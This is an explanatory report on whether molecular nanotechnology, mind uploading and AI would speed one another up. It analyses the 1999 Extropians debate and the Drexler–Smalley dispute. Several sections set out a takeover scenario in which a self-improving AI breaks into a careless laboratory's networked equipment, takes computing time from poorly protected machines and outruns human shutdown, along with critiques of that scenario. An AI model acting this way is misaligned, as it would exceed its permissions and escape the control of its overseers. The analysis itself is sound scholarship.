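# Would nanotechnology, uploads and AI speed one another up? The claim of mutual bootstrapping in takeoff scenarios

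## What are seed technologies, and what does the claim say?

Molecular nanotechnology, mind uploading and artificial intelligence (AI) appear together in many forecasts of very rapid technological change. Molecular nanotechnology is manufacturing that places atoms or molecules by design. An upload is a working computer emulation of a particular human brain. Because an upload would also be an intelligence inside a computer, this report uses "synthetic AI" for intelligence that people engineer or train without copying anyone's brain. Some futurists hold that whichever of the three comes first would soon produce the other two. This idea, called mutual bootstrapping, has circulated since the 1990s among transhumanists, who want to use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology.

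A seed technology is one that, once it exists, is enough to bring about other transformative technologies quickly. The phrase is not an established term, and most writers just name the technologies individually. The researcher Anders Sandberg, in a definition on Nanotechnology Now's *Singularity* page, wrote of a future acceleration "powered by nanotechnology, neuroscience, AI, and perhaps uploading". *Paths to the Singularity* (Clemmensen, 1996) used a collective name, "threshold technologies", but its list included genetic engineering and neural implants and left out uploads. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) used the looser word "ultratechnology", which included even AI well below the human level. Which technologies count is therefore partly a matter of choice, and an argument made for one list does not automatically apply to another.

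### The three technologies

Nanotechnology here means the kind that the engineer Eric Drexler proposed in the 1980s, not the ordinary materials science that the word now often covers. Its central device is the assembler, a molecular machine that builds other structures, including copies of itself, from simple raw materials. This copying would make assemblers powerful. If, for illustration, each took a day to build another, one would become about a billion in thirty days, and all of them could then make something else. A nanofactory would put similar machinery inside a self-contained plant that could make most products, including another nanofactory. As of late 2026, neither exists. Researchers have moved single atoms with microscope tips, and IBM has spelled its name in xenon atoms, but nobody has built a general-purpose molecular machine that copies itself.

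Uploads are also called "whole brain emulations" or "ems". *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes two ways to make one: replacing parts of the brain gradually, or scanning the brain and loading the result into a computer. Takeoff scenarios mostly assume scanning. *Paths to Uploading* (Brown, 1999), a post to the transhumanist Extropians mailing list, lists three requirements: advanced computers, advanced sensors, and knowledge of how the brain works. A successful upload would keep the original person's memory and skills. Its owner could copy it at almost no cost, turning one good engineer into a thousand, and could run it faster than a living brain if the hardware allowed. As of late 2026, nobody has uploaded a human being. Researchers have partially simulated the nervous systems of small animals, such as the roundworm and the fruit fly, and parts of the mouse brain.

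Synthetic AI is the only one of these technologies that already exists. By late 2026 AI systems write software and carry out research tasks under human direction, though no publicly known system runs a whole programme of laboratory research and engineering without people. Takeoff scenarios usually assume much more capable AI. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity. Neuromorphic AI falls between ordinary synthetic AI and uploads. It borrows principles from the brain without emulating any particular brain, and it is relevant to the link from uploads to AI.

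### Takeoff, seed AI and hardware overhang

Takeoff is the period in which technological capability grows far faster than it does now. It need not be sudden or happen in one place. A takeoff is local if it happens inside a single project or country that outruns the rest of the world. People who agree about takeoff can disagree sharply about whether it would be local. In an exchange reproduced in Brown's *RE: Paths to Uploading* (1999), Sandberg objected to talk of a single superintelligence ("it") and expected many AIs to reach superintelligence at institutes, companies and government projects around the world.

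Local takeoff scenarios usually rely on a seed AI, an AI that can improve its own design. Yudkowsky's version starts out below human intelligence and redesigns itself to become more intelligent, using each gain to make the next redesign, until it passes human ability. A seed AI is narrower than a seed technology, which has to deliver something beyond its own improvement. A program could in principle become very good at rewriting its own code without being able to build anything physical.

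How fast a new kind of mind could work depends partly on hardware overhang, the computing power already available beyond what that mind needs. An old estimate by Bostrom put the human brain at roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second, assuming 10¹¹ neurons, 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal. The roboticist Hans Moravec, scaling up from the retina, got 10¹⁴. Suppose Moravec is right and a computer capable of 10¹⁷ operations a second already exists when the software is written. Its owner could then run a thousand minds at once or, if the work divides well across processors, one mind a thousand times faster than a person, which would fit a year of thought into less than nine hours.

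Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, gave a reason to expect an overhang, though he did not use the term. He thought the software was likely to be tricky to write, with many false starts, so self-aware machines would probably come only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. Brown (1999), in a later post also titled *RE: Paths to Uploading*, described a scenario that depends on such an overhang. His explicit condition was that nobody writes the first program able to code like a human until hardware much faster than the human mind is available, and he granted that without this condition the danger goes away. For uploads, part of the overhang may already exist, since the fastest supercomputers of 2026 exceed both of the figures above and there is still no upload to run on them. But the requirement rises by several orders of magnitude if an emulation has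 to model the electrical behaviour of each cell in detail, and nobody knows whether it does.

### Six links

Help can run in either direction between each pair of technologies, which makes six directed links. (Bostrom later coined the term "technology coupling" for a reliable tendency of one technology to lead to another.)

| Link | Proposed mechanism |
|---|---|
| AI to nanotechnology | An AI designs the first assembler and directs the equipment that builds it |
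| AI to uploads | An AI works out how to scan a brain and which details an emulation must keep |
| Nanotechnology to AI | Assemblers make computers so powerful that crude programs can search their way to intelligence |
| Nanotechnology to uploads | Molecular devices record a brain's structure, and assembler-made computers run the emulation |
| Uploads to nanotechnology | Fast copies of skilled engineers get through decades of design work in a short time |
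| Uploads to AI | Researchers study a running emulation and simplify it until it no longer copies anyone |

Some of these links are less direct than others. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) expected the first superintelligence to quickly develop any technology that people could already foresee, including mature molecular manufacturing, and he listed uploading as one of the applications of molecular manufacturing. His route from AI to uploads therefore runs through nanotechnology, so a delay in developing the assembler would also delay uploads. He was more specific about how uploads could lead to AI. In 1998 he thought that once engineers knew enough to wire up a brain neuron by neuron, they could probably replace whole blocks of a thousand neurons with something that needed much less computation. Enough of these replacements would produce a neuromorphic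 AI that no longer emulated any particular person.

The links also differ in what they supply. AI and uploads supply more designers, or faster ones, while nanotechnology supplies equipment such as computers, instruments and machine tools. Clemmensen wrote that assemblers could build essentially anything "that can be designed", so they would still need someone able to design for them. For the link from nanotechnology to AI, Yudkowsky proposed doing the design work beforehand. Programmers would write a "brute-force" seed AI, one that makes up for poor intelligence with sheer search, and run it once nanotechnology delivered powerful enough computers. Under this plan, AI would arrive soon after the first molecular computers. Yudkowsky thought brute force was worth trying, but he did not claim to know that it could reach human intelligence.

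### Three claims of different strength

Writers on takeoff often run together three claims that need very different amounts of evidence.

The weak claim is that each technology helps the others. This is hard to deny, since faster computers help with brain scans, brain scans may teach AI researchers something, and AI already helps chemists. Brown held roughly this view in late 1998. He thought no single breakthrough would deliver everything, so the world would get "a faster version of the tech advance we are familiar with". Someone can accept all of this without expecting a takeoff.

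According to the middle claim, each technology would make the others arrive within a few years. Testing this requires a baseline, because two inventions can arrive close together when both were due anyway. Yudkowsky gave each technology a date on the assumption that progress continued at its current rate and that none of the other technologies had yet arrived: 2010 for nanotechnology, 2020 for AI, and 2040 for uploading. He said the dates were guesses, and the first two have passed without the events he had in mind, but the method is sound. In *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he estimated that uploading would take four years once nanotechnology arrived. If nanotechnology arrived in 2010, uploading would then arrive in about 2014 instead of 2040. That 26-year difference is the effect that the middle claim asserts for the link from nanotechnology to uploading.

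The strong claim is that any one of the technologies is enough to bring about the others, so the order in which they arrive hardly matters. Clemmensen wrote of his own list that "any one of these technologies could precipitate the singularity", meaning the point where progress becomes so fast that everything physically possible is soon within reach. The entity that emerged could then produce the remaining technologies at will. If it chose to stay hidden at first, people would think that all the technologies had matured at once.

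The strong claim differs from the middle claim in two ways. It requires the first technology to be enough to bring about the others, whatever the state of their fields, and it requires the gaps to be too short for anything important to happen in them. A gap of a few years is too long. Yudkowsky's second clock put military nanotechnology capable of mass destruction at three months and uploading at four years. He accepted that nanotechnology would lead quickly to uploads, but he still cared enormously about the order because he thought a war might come in between. Bostrom also wanted superintelligence first, because it could help control the dangers of nanotechnology. A world that got nanotechnology first would have to survive those dangers and then face superintelligence as well. An author can therefore believe in fast links and still reject the strong claim.

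### What the strong claim requires

T(X→Y) is the time from the arrival of X to the arrival of Y when X comes first and people, or machines, take the quickest route from one to the other. Three technologies give six such times, and the strong claim requires all six to be short. The quickest route may go through the third technology. Suppose the direct route from nanotechnology to AI takes thirty years and the other five direct routes take a few months each. A world that gets nanotechnology first can then reach AI through uploads within about a year, so T(nanotechnology→AI) is still short.

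Now suppose the link from nanotechnology to uploads also takes thirty years. If AI comes first, all three technologies still arrive within a year, but if nanotechnology comes first, the other two take about thirty years. The order now matters a great deal, even though the links between AI and uploads are fast. The strong claim therefore holds only if each technology has a fast route to both of the others.

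Brown (1999), in *RE: Major Technologies*, sketched futures in which nanotechnology is in that position. If automated engineering and nanotechnology develop together, and fast computers already exist, the first assembler sets off rapid improvement in almost every field, and superhuman minds appear within a decade. If automated engineering is the harder problem, the first assemblers are specialised devices and mature nanotechnology takes decades more. The speed of takeoff therefore depends on what other technologies people have when the first assembler arrives. Clemmensen himself came to doubt that nanotechnology could go first. Brown (1999), in *RE: Nanotech Arms Race*, quotes him as calling nanotechnology without superintelligence "essentially impossible". If so, nanotechnology would be a product of takeoff rather than a possible starting point.

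Most of the strong claim's six requirements depend on the same two assumptions, so they are more likely to hold or fail together than if they were independent. If they were independent and each had an 80 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all six held would be only about 26 per cent.

One assumption is that more thinking speeds up research. AI and uploads offer more thought per day, but this brings an assembler sooner only if a shortage of thought is what delays it. Brown's seed AI compresses years of programming into days or hours, which is plausible for work that consists of writing and running code. Faster thinking doesn't shorten the time an experiment on molecules or brain tissue takes to run.

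The other assumption is that a project can get the laboratories, machine tools, materials and computers it needs, and the money or authority to use them. In Clemmensen's scenario, the machine intelligence buys control of suitable companies and orders new tools from them. He thought this stage would take three weeks at most, even under human-level direction. Sandberg (1999) asked how many laboratories even have equipment that an AI could operate over the internet. He also pointed out that a company whose software invented a cancer drug every minute would still have to test each one for years before selling it.

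## Who first made the argument, and what did it assume?

The mutual bootstrapping argument has no single inventor. Its parts appeared one at a time from 1965 onwards, and Clemmensen stated the strong claim in 1996. Its assumptions are easiest to see in a dispute on the Extropians mailing list on 6 and 7 January 1999. Brown described a scenario in which an AI gets nanotechnology within days, and Sandberg listed Brown's unstated assumptions. Yudkowsky mostly sided with Brown. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports that Sandberg and Yudkowsky had recently met online to debate AI futures again.

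### Statements before 1999

The oldest part of the argument concerns AI alone. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one. Good's paragraph doesn't assume that anyone can build an assembler or scan a brain. Yudkowsky later began a long paper on the intelligence explosion with that paragraph.

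Drexler supplied the physical side in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He argued that assemblers would make computers far smaller and faster, and that AI would greatly speed up engineering design, including the design of molecular machines. He also thought engineers might copy the brain's structure in fast hardware before anyone fully understood thought, which comes close to an upload. So several of the six links were in print by 1986. But Drexler thought the order of events mattered, and much of the book is about who gets assemblers first and what defences exist when they do.

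Vinge's 1993 essay listed several ways greater-than-human intelligence might arise: computers or large networks that wake up, close links between people and machines, and biological improvements to the brain. He expected such an intelligence to create still more intelligent ones, faster and faster. This resembles the strong claim because any one route would be enough, but he treated them as alternative routes to the same result and did not argue that each would produce the others. His list included neither assemblers nor uploads. A year later, in *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson considered a future without human-level AI in which most people would still work for a living.

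Clemmensen last revised his paper in April 1996. In January 2002 he told SL4, a mailing list about the singularity, that it had gone missing, and the writer Damien Broderick reposted a copy he had kept. The archive therefore files the paper under 2002.

Most of Brown's scenario already appears in the paper. Clemmensen expected the first superhuman intelligence to be a partnership between people and software on the internet. Once it was slightly more inventive than the cleverest human, it would rewrite its own software until it made the best possible use of every computer on the network, which he thought would take a few hours at most. It would use the companies it bought to get the tools for building assemblers only after this rewriting was finished. He was so confident of the result that he called research in any other field a waste of resources if the partnership could be achieved soon.

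His claim about "any one of these technologies" has less support than it seems to. Of the four on his list, he did not see how genetic engineering could improve people quickly, and he called the idea behind neural implants unproven. He thought an assembler would set off a singularity mainly by providing a huge increase in computing power. The claim therefore depends largely on a single mechanism, providing more computing power to an intelligence that is already improving itself.

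### Brown's scenario

The 1999 thread started as a discussion of how to make an upload. On 5 January a member, Bryan Moss, suggested that people sketch the next few major technologies for fun, and Brown offered two futures. In one, seed AI turns out to be relatively easy and becomes a superintelligence between 2010 and 2030. In the other it doesn't, and for about a decade all technology improves as fast as computers were improving in 1999. This general progress, helped by faster computers, brings advanced nanotechnology and uploading within a few years of each other. Neither has to produce the other, so their close arrival would not be evidence for the middle claim.

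Sandberg asked why Brown expected one superintelligence and not many. Brown answered on 6 January with the scenario itself:

1. Hardware equal to the human brain becomes available several years before anyone writes a human-level AI.
2. A self-improving AI starts up on this surplus hardware. Provided it does not hit a bottleneck, it goes from slightly above human level to superintelligence in a matter of days at most, too fast for people to interfere.
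3. It invents a general-purpose assembler.
4. It uses somebody's automated laboratory equipment to build one.
5. It moves itself onto much faster infrastructure within hours.
6. A few hours after that, it is a "Power", the list's word for a being far beyond human understanding.

This covers the link from AI to nanotechnology and part of the return link, since nanotechnology gives the AI better hardware. It does not involve uploads. In a later post, Brown wrote that if self-improvement could take off early, the first superintelligence would appear decades before human uploading was possible. He was defending one fast path and did not argue that the other starting points would work equally well.

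### Sandberg's list

A little over an hour later, Sandberg replied that the story depended on "a lot of unsaid assumptions" and sounded to him like a Hollywood meme. The table lists the assumptions in his order, with his first point split in two. The right-hand column sorts them by subject, which Sandberg did not do.

| | What Brown's scenario assumes | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only hardware separates a human-level AI from a superintelligence, because the AI can write its own software easily and very fast | Research speed |
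| 2 | Extra processing power makes the AI smarter | Research speed |
| 3 | Self-improvement happens on a timescale shorter than days | Research speed |
| 4 | No other system can interfere | Order of arrival |
| 5 | The AI can invent anything it needs | Research speed |
| 6 | It has easy access to somebody's automated laboratory | Resource access |
| 7 | It can outwit any human in all respects | Resource access |

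The fourth assumption depends on order of arrival, since it is much easier to believe if no other capable AI exists yet. The seventh is about access. In Sandberg's example, an AI tricks someone into connecting an experimental computer to the internet.

### Research speed

Yudkowsky thought Sandberg had misread the first assumption, and that Brown was supposing software was harder than hardware, which would explain the overhang. Sandberg agreed that this was quite possible, but pointed out that it was a problem for the scenario, because software hard enough to delay human researchers for years is also hard for the AI that has to improve it. He expected the task to need many person-years and a wide range of skills.

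This is probably the most damaging objection in the exchange. The overhang is large because the software is difficult, and that difficulty also slows the AI down. Brown's argument required the extra speed to outweigh the extra difficulty, but neither he nor Yudkowsky could measure the extra difficulty.

Brown estimated how much faster than a person the AI could program. He supposed that it gained a factor of 100 from fast hardware and another factor of 100 from being a natural programmer, so it could do a person-year of programming in just under an hour. A major redesign would take several person-years, so the first few rounds would be slow enough for people to watch. But he also thought the true speed-up could plausibly be anything from a thousandth to a billion, which means a person-year of programming could take the AI anywhere from a thousand years to about 30 milliseconds.

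Yudkowsky's own figures were just as far apart. He privately expected milliseconds, and wrote "hours or days" only because people would otherwise accuse him of exaggerating. He also called centuries equally plausible if there was a bottleneck. Sandberg doubted milliseconds even for molecular computers, unless the work could be split into many parts that rarely needed to communicate. Brown's timetable of days follows from his bet on late software and very fast hardware.

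On the second assumption, Yudkowsky compared extra processors to extra neurons. He thought a patient would get smarter if surgeons could add neurons to the brain and integrate them. He also expected much of the AI's work to be guided search, in which more computing power gives noticeably better answers. Sandberg, a neuroscientist, replied that intelligence depends on how neurons connect, so integrating the new ones was the whole problem. He added that a known mouse gene causes enormous brain growth, but that growth alone does not put the connections in the right places.

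In a separate reply to Brown, Sandberg put the question of speed more exactly. If making an AI of a certain intelligence takes effort E, does making one twice as intelligent take half of E, the same amount, twice as much, or E squared? To see how much the answer affects speed, we can assume that an AI with twice the intelligence does twice as much research in a month, and that the first doubling takes one month.

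- If every doubling needs the same effort, each takes half as long as the one before, and the entire series is over within two months.
- If the effort doubles each time, every doubling takes a month.
- If the effort grows with the square of intelligence, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and ten of them take 85 years.

Sandberg also questioned whether doubling intelligence would double programming ability. If the gain is smaller, all three cases get slower. A human-level AI might also run more slowly than a person, and its makers would then do better to keep using human programmers.

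Finney (1999), another member of the list, found the squared case plausible. He pictured intelligence as a search through a tree of possible actions. With three options at every step, looking ten steps ahead means checking about 59,000 sequences, and looking twenty steps ahead means checking about 3.5 billion, which is 59,000 squared. A computer a thousand times faster can look only about six steps further ahead. Better rules for ignoring bad branches can help more, but Finney expected them to be much harder to find. He thought industrial research showed the same pattern, since research effort keeps growing while doubling times have stayed fairly stable for about a century.

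Brown asked why, in that case, people are so much smarter than apes when their brains are not that much bigger. He suggested that evolution had found a way to restate problems in simpler terms that lets humans avoid much of the search. He also pointed out that one or two extra steps of search seem decisive in chess. The ape comparison is a good reason to doubt that intelligence must always get harder to improve at Finney's rate, but it is much weaker evidence that an AI would find the next such shortcut within days.

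The fifth assumption led to an argument about skill. Yudkowsky asked how long a modern person, sent back a hundred thousand years, would need to out-invent hunters who had used spears all their lives. "Skill is a poor substitute for smartness," he wrote, and an AI that got stuck could look up the answer on the internet. Sandberg thought the example supported his side. He argued that the traveller would succeed by already knowing about steam engines and metalworking, not by being a genius, and would then face the harder job of building them. He asked how a mind with only a common-sense database, no scientific education and no experience of having a body would design a good robot body. Yudkowsky's remark about the internet partly answers this, because an AI can read what engineers have published, but it does not address the practical skill that engineers learn by making things.

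### Access to resources

When Sandberg asked about laboratories on the internet, Yudkowsky cited one that let students use a scanning tunnelling probe, a microscope tip that can move single atoms. He had previously assumed that an AI would break into DNA sequencers and protein synthesis machines, but he now thought the probe would probably be faster.

Brown answered, in a passage Sandberg quotes at length, that most laboratories would be automated by 2010 to 2030, and that many would have their robots on the same network as their internet connection. The AI would need to break into only one laboratory where somebody had been careless. Brown also thought the AI could expand several thousand times over by taking unused computing time on badly protected machines, which would cut the time for a major redesign to a few minutes.

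Sandberg replied that this would look like an enormous computer worm. The program would use up processors everywhere and fill the network with its own traffic, and system operators would notice. He had seen a neural network that could tell what users were doing and what kind of people they were, and he thought it would detect such a program immediately. He also doubted that an AI that had only ever written better versions of itself could suddenly become expert at breaking into systems, and then at engineering, without attracting attention.

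Brown's point about carelessness is strong, because an attacker only has to succeed once. But it only helps show that an AI could take control of a laboratory's instruments, which is what the two men were arguing about. They said very little about whether those instruments could build an assembler. A student's tunnelling probe can push atoms around on a surface, which is a long way from making a machine that copies itself.

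The spear-hunter argument also became one about resources. On 11 January another member, Michael Lorrey, objected that survival skills were irrelevant because engineering would matter more once people had met their basic needs. Sandberg agreed, but thought Yudkowsky would have starved by then. Progress needs a surplus that somebody has to produce first, just as an AI project needs machines and materials before it can make anything better.

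### Order of arrival

Brown assumed that the first human-level AI would become a superintelligence before the second one existed. Yudkowsky agreed: "In a supersaturated solution, the first crystal wins." Sandberg answered that in a solution full of small crystals, none can grow. Both pictures are right about crystals, so the issue is how many capable AIs there are when one of them starts to improve quickly. (Yudkowsky argued over much the same issue with Hanson in 2008.)

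Sandberg also asked why human level should be the critical point. Simpler systems might be able to improve themselves, or self-improvement might require something far more advanced than a human mind. If simpler systems could do it, many self-improving systems could exist before anyone built a human-level one. Sandberg also suggested that defenders might not need a system as intelligent as the attacker, whereas Yudkowsky bet that a "tame" AI would have to be smarter than whatever it was guarding. Sandberg compared the defending system to a watchdog, which is much less intelligent than a burglar but still very hard to get past. The system would know its own network and could always cut the connection.

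Contributors also discussed which technology would come first. In *Major Technologies*, posted the evening before Brown's scenario, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that nanotechnology might come first and supply the hardware for a seed AI. He wanted people to attempt a singularity as soon as that hardware existed. But he thought the available programs would be too simple to succeed, and that programs designed for unlimited computing power would need months of debugging. He expected someone to destroy the Earth during those months with "grey goo", tiny machines that copy themselves without limit. Yudkowsky talked of milliseconds once the right AI was running on the right hardware, but he expected a fatal delay if nanotechnology came first. By August another contributor, signing as Robert, was arguing that the order of uploads and superintelligence depended on whether molecular computers or assemblers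 came first.

Yudkowsky told Sandberg that the final result would be extreme and that human actions and initial conditions would have little influence on it, because there was too much positive feedback. Sandberg drew the opposite conclusion, since positive feedback amplifies small differences and should therefore make the process very sensitive to how it begins. This matters for the strong claim, which requires that the starting technology make little difference. Yudkowsky could still be right if all paths led to the same end point, but positive feedback alone does not show that they do.

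### What Brown conceded

Brown admitted that his story sounded like Hollywood and said that he hadn't believed it at first. He defended it by arguing that it rested on the same assumptions that make a singularity possible. Sandberg accepted that these assumptions would make a singularity possible, but not that a singularity required them. Sandberg wrote that in Vinge's original version, humanity as a whole simply gets better at increasing intelligence, which could happen in far less dramatic ways. He expected fifty years of change from nanotechnology merging with biotechnology, from brain science and from a theory of complex systems. He thought nanotechnology would "simply emerge" as a very useful way of making things, and that people would quarrel over who got the benefits.

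About two hours after Sandberg's reply, Brown restated his case. He called the objections cogent, and said that the scenario was neither inevitable nor even the most likely outcome. It became a serious possibility only if six things were true (he numbered two of them 5):

1. People can build an AI that writes software as well as a human does.
2. They do not manage it until hardware much faster than the human mind is available.
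3. They manage it before methods of raising human intelligence make much progress.
4. Beings far more intelligent than humans are possible.
5. Greater intelligence does not need an explosive increase in computing power. Doubling it might take 2, 10 or even 100 times the speed, but not vastly more.
6. Slower, less intelligent beings can win if they have more resources, but the advantage they need grows exponentially with the gap, until winning becomes impossible.

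He wrote that the problem went away if any one of these assumptions was false. The first, fourth and fifth concern research speed; the second and third concern order of arrival; and the sixth concerns resources.

The fifth condition is too weak to support his conclusion. If each doubling of intelligence takes 100 times the computing power, a computer 10,000 times faster than necessary allows only two doublings, which makes the AI four times as intelligent. To get further before it has new hardware, the AI has to keep finding better software, which again raises Sandberg's question about effort.

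Brown partly conceded several of Sandberg's points. He agreed that intelligence is not completely general, so an AI somewhat above human level might be no better than an average person at some tasks. In his sixth condition, he accepted that people with enough resources can defeat a more intelligent opponent. He thought they would be safe if they shut the AI down as soon as it began to compress years of programming into days, but he didn't believe the researchers who had built it would do so. He had already allowed for a range of speeds so wide that it included failure. He went further in the later post, writing that if rapid self-improvement requires a mind already well beyond human level, neither a seed AI nor an upload becomes "an instant demigod", and society gets several decades of gradual improvement instead.

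Brown did not concede that the AI would have trouble getting skills from the internet, that rivals would exist in time to matter, or that laboratories would be hard to break into. Neither the laboratory nor the assembler is among his six conditions. He wrote that once the AI was intelligent enough, everyone was talking about the same scenario, so he would not repeat the rest. All six conditions could therefore be true even if the AI could not build an assembler.

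## Would AI or uploads quickly produce nanotechnology?

AI could probably shorten the design work for an assembler a great deal. But someone would still have to do the laboratory work of making the first molecular parts, testing them and using them to make better ones. In 1999 and 2000, people on the mailing lists could only argue about how hard that would be. Since 2025, a Canadian company has published experiments that help settle some of those arguments.

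### From a design to a nanofactory

In Brown's 1999 scenario, the AI invents an assembler and then builds it with somebody's laboratory equipment. The scenario covers the whole process in two lines, but the process has at least six steps.

| Step | What it involves | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Choosing a structure for every part and a chemical reaction for every join | Thinking |
| Simulation | Calculating whether the parts hold their shape and the reactions go as planned | Computing, with experiments as a check |
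| First synthesis | Making a few parts and joining them | Laboratory |
| Working assembler | Combining tools, a positioning arm, power and control in one device | Laboratory, with repeated redesign |
| Self-replication | Getting the device to build a complete copy of itself from simple materials | Laboratory, then machine time |
| General nanofactory | Organising vast numbers of these devices to make large products | Design and large-scale engineering |

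An AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a person might speed up design by roughly that factor. It would speed up simulation less, because simulations also take computer time, and once synthesis begins it would often have to wait for instruments and reactions. A part that fails in the laboratory has to be redesigned and tested again, so the total time also depends heavily on how many rounds the project takes.

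### Two routes

One route to nanotechnology, which Drexler proposed in the 1980s according to Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology's spring*, is to start with the molecular machinery of living cells and make it more like ordinary machines. Cells already contain a programmable builder, the ribosome, which makes proteins, and many proteins are small machines. An engineer can design a new protein, order the DNA that codes for it and get bacteria to produce it. The plan is to design proteins that assemble themselves in water into a simple device for placing molecules. Each device would then build a stiffer one from tougher materials, until the machines no longer needed protein or water. Nobody has yet built a protein device that can start this sequence.

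The other route is diamond mechanosynthesis, which builds diamond-like structures by pressing reactive molecules into place. Chemists normally let huge numbers of molecules collide at random and control the result through temperature, solvent and choice of ingredients. In mechanosynthesis, a tool holds one reactive fragment and pushes it against the spot where the new bond should form. Diamond suits this because it is stiff, so heat does not shake the parts far out of position.

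Robert Freitas, who has worked on this route for more than two decades, says that practical manufacturing needs control over the position of each component and an enormous number of assembly operations running in parallel. In 2002, he and Ralph Merkle presented a tool for placing pairs of carbon atoms on diamond, though it existed only in calculations. Freitas received the first patent on diamond mechanosynthesis in 2010.

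The protein route would be easier for an AI to start, because commercial laboratories already make proteins to order. The diamond route leads more directly to the machines Drexler described, but no comparable industry exists to support it.

### The July 2000 thread

Fabulich (2000), in *No nanotech before AI*, argued that assemblers would be of little use without AI. People already have cranes and robot arms, but nobody tells robots to turn a pile of steel into a skyscraper. He expected the first assembler to leave engineers in the same position, with good manipulators but no way to automate a large project. He thought that without AI, they might not solve this problem within the century.

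Fabulich concluded that nobody could win a race against AI by developing nanotechnology first. Like Clemmensen's later doubts, this counts against the strong claim, because it rules out nanotechnology as a starting point. It also doesn't show that AI would be enough, since Fabulich could be right even if an AI took decades to produce an assembler.

In *No AI for Nano/No Nano for copyloads*, Robert Bradbury (2000) disagreed about the need for AI. He wrote that engineers needed "matter compilers" (programs that turn a description of an object into assembly instructions), software to check designs, and a huge library of molecular parts such as gears, pumps and motors, each made of a few hundred thousand to a few million atoms. With tested parts and tools like those of the chip industry, progress could be fast. But the chip industry's tools had taken a long time to develop, so he did not expect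 this to happen quickly without a breakthrough in the speed of writing software.

That condition looks different now that AI writes a great deal of software. AI could help with Bradbury's compilers and checking tools and could fill a library with designs, but somebody would still have to make and test the parts.

In another message, Bradbury worried about a shortage of engineers. If diamond assembly arrived in 2010, as one forecast predicted, the engineers it needed were just entering high school, and few of them were planning such a career. He added that Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* was eight years old and nobody had yet produced an atom-by-atom design for the computers it described, although he believed suitable software existed. Yudkowsky had suggested in the same exchange that teams of engineers might at first have to assemble anything complicated by hand, watching for errors,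 with prices starting at thousands or millions of dollars a gram and falling about tenfold a year. This scenario is much more gradual than his other writing of the period would suggest.

Hanson objected that "assembly and construction use intelligence, just as design does". He doubted that anyone could take a design for a bridge, throw some "nanodust" at it and tell the dust to build the bridge over there. Hibbert, another member, added that the dust could not determine where to put the bridge, how deep to sink its supports or how to allow for local wind.

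Three people replied that molecules would make assembly easier:

- Finney blamed most of the difficulty of construction on imperfect materials and imperfect workmanship. With perfect parts and atomic precision, a machine could work by rote, checking each step and perhaps throwing away anything flawed. He granted that fitting a bridge to its site would remain a challenge.
- John Clark gave six reasons why handling atoms takes less intelligence than work on an assembly line. Among them were that atoms of an element are identical, that nobody can damage them, and that they combine in only a few ways.
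- Bradbury asked what IQ a bacterium has. Parts can assemble themselves if someone shakes them together, and the hard problem is designing parts that will do so.

Hanson answered that a builder can replace intelligence during assembly with better design or more controlled conditions, but that this may not be cheaper and may have limits. This seems right, and it explains how AI could help. An intelligent controller would still need an assembler to control, but it might make a cruder one useful sooner by noticing errors and working around them.

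Hanson also estimated how much nanotechnology would be worth without cheap intelligence. He treated it as physical capital for manufacturing. Manufacturing was about 17 per cent of the US economy, and physical capital received about 20 per cent of income, so manufacturing equipment accounted for roughly 3.5 per cent of income. Hanson wrote that making this equipment free would be worth about one year's economic growth. Cheap labour in every industry, from AI or uploads, would be worth far more. His estimate leaves out products that ordinary factories cannot make at any price, and most people in the thread were excited about those products. He accepted the idea of a factory that could largely reproduce itself with atomic precision, but he refused to assume it could do anything anyone asked.

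### The dispute between Drexler and Smalley

All of this assumed that assemblers are possible. Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecule buckminsterfullerene, argued in the September 2001 issue of *Scientific American* that they are impossible. Drexler's *Machine-Phase Nanotechnology* (2001) appeared in the same issue.

Smalley had two objections. The "fat fingers" problem is that a reaction involves about ten neighbouring atoms as well as the one being moved. Controlling all of them would take many manipulators, which are themselves made of atoms, and there is not enough room for them. The "sticky fingers" problem is that an atom may bond to the manipulator and not come off.

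*A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) gives a sympathetic account of Drexler's replies. Drexler answered the sticky-fingers objection by citing experiments in which researchers had already placed single atoms. On fat fingers, he said that a tool with a few atoms at its tip could do the job, without ten manipulators in such a small space. He also pointed to enzymes and ribosomes, which carry out precise reactions without a separate finger for every atom.

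In a published exchange in 2003, Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but said that enzymes work in water. He asked how Drexler's machines could make materials such as silicon or steel if they also needed water, and, if they didn't, what chemistry they would use that chemists had missed for centuries. Drexler replied that his factories would use neither water nor fingers. Machinery would hold reactive molecules and control how they came together, preventing unwanted reactions. Smalley was not persuaded, and replied that atoms do not go where a computer program directs them.

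Rintamaki thinks Drexler won. That is reasonable on the narrow question of whether the two objections proved assemblers impossible, since a ribosome is a counterexample to any general claim that programmable molecular assembly can't work. But Smalley asked a good question about chemistry outside water, which only experiments could answer.

*A Matter of Size*, the US National Academies' 2006 review of the American government's nanotechnology programme, took a middle position on assemblers. It said that theorists could calculate what such manufacturing systems might do, but that nobody could yet predict reliably which reactions they could use, how fast or efficient they would be, or how often they would make errors. It did not say that assemblers were impossible, and it recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations linked to the theory.

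Richard Jones, a physicist, is more doubtful about the diamond route. In Soft Machines' *The slow road to digital matter*, he considers three explanations for its slow progress: politics, practical difficulty and a mistaken concept. He finds the political explanation unconvincing because proving a Nobel laureate wrong is good for a scientist's career, and China had no reason to follow an American quarrel. He objects to the concept because life uses different engineering principles at this scale. Inside a cell, everything jiggles constantly, surfaces stick together and water is thick enough to make inertia negligible. Cells exploit these conditions with parts that assemble themselves and molecules that change shape, while Drexler tries to avoid them with rigid gears and bearings.

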